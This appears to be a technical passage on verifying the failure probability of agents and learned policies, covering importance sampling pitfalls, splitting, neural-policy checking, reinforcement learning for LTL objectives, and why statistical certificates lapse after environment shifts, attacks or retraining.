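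The method can be badly misleading if failures also happen in a way the analyst did not expect. Suppose a power cut, with probability 0.1% per run, causes a failure. The analyst tunes the simulator on a few trial runs without power cuts, and the tuned version lowers their probability to 0.001%. A set of 700 runs then has a more than 99% chance of containing no power cut. If it contains none, the estimate will be close to 0.0125%, with a reassuringly small standard error, although the true probability of failure is nine times higher. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because in rare cases a single run with a power cut, which has a weight of about 100, makes it far too high.

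Splitting copies the runs that get closer to failure and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Of 1,000 simulated runs, about 50 drop the first request. The simulator makes 20 copies of each of these and continues them with fresh randomness, then repeats this after the second drop. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that reach the next drop at each stage. Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, so it does not work with recorded runs. It also helps little when failures come without warning, as about half of the stockouts in Gross's platelet model did. Agarwal and colleagues suggest both techniques as improvements to their algorithm.

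### Neural policies and training

Statistical checking can treat a neural network as a black box because it needs only the runs. Many probabilistic tools for neural policies, however, estimate only how likely the network is to choose an unsafe action when its input varies within a given region. Of the six probabilistic methods that Marzari and colleagues compare, only two cover behaviour over several steps. The probability of an unsafe action in one region does not give a failure rate, because the policy's actions determine how often the agent enters that region.

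Training can aim directly at long-run requirements. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) translate requirements that no finite beginning can violate, such as G F maintenance, into rewards, so that a standard algorithm for average rewards can learn from one uninterrupted run. The method can also maximise a second average reward among the policies that best satisfy the requirement, for example to minimise drops while maintenance keeps recurring. The method is guaranteed to converge if the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other.

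*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* covers every LTL objective but shows that the rewards may need memory. For example, if a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that never stops has the same long-run average reward as one that stopped once long ago, unless the reward depends on the number of past visits. With such memory, an algorithm can learn optimal policies by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. Both convergence results hold only in the limit, so a policy from a finite training run still has to be checked.

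### When a certificate no longer applies

A statistical certificate covers the policy, environment and users that produced the runs. It may no longer hold after even a small change in the environment. For example, if an agent has a certified failure probability of 0.1% per 200-step episode, a shift of 0.0005 percentage points in the transition probabilities at each step could double that probability.

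An attacker can do more damage by searching for inputs that ordinary users almost never send. If one episode in a million contains an input that always makes the agent fail, 2,995 test episodes have only a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can cause a failure every time. Simulated attacks help only against the strategies included in the test, whereas the minimum probability computed by a model checker covers every strategy in the model.

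A retrained policy needs its own test. An engineer can sometimes reuse old logs through importance sampling if the logs include the old policy's probability of choosing each action, but most of the data may be unusable. Suppose the operator has 2,995 recorded episodes of the trained policy, each with ten requests, and wants to assess an agent that always acts carefully. The trained policy handled all ten requests carefully in only 0.6% of episodes, so about 18 are usable as whole episodes, each with a weight of 165.
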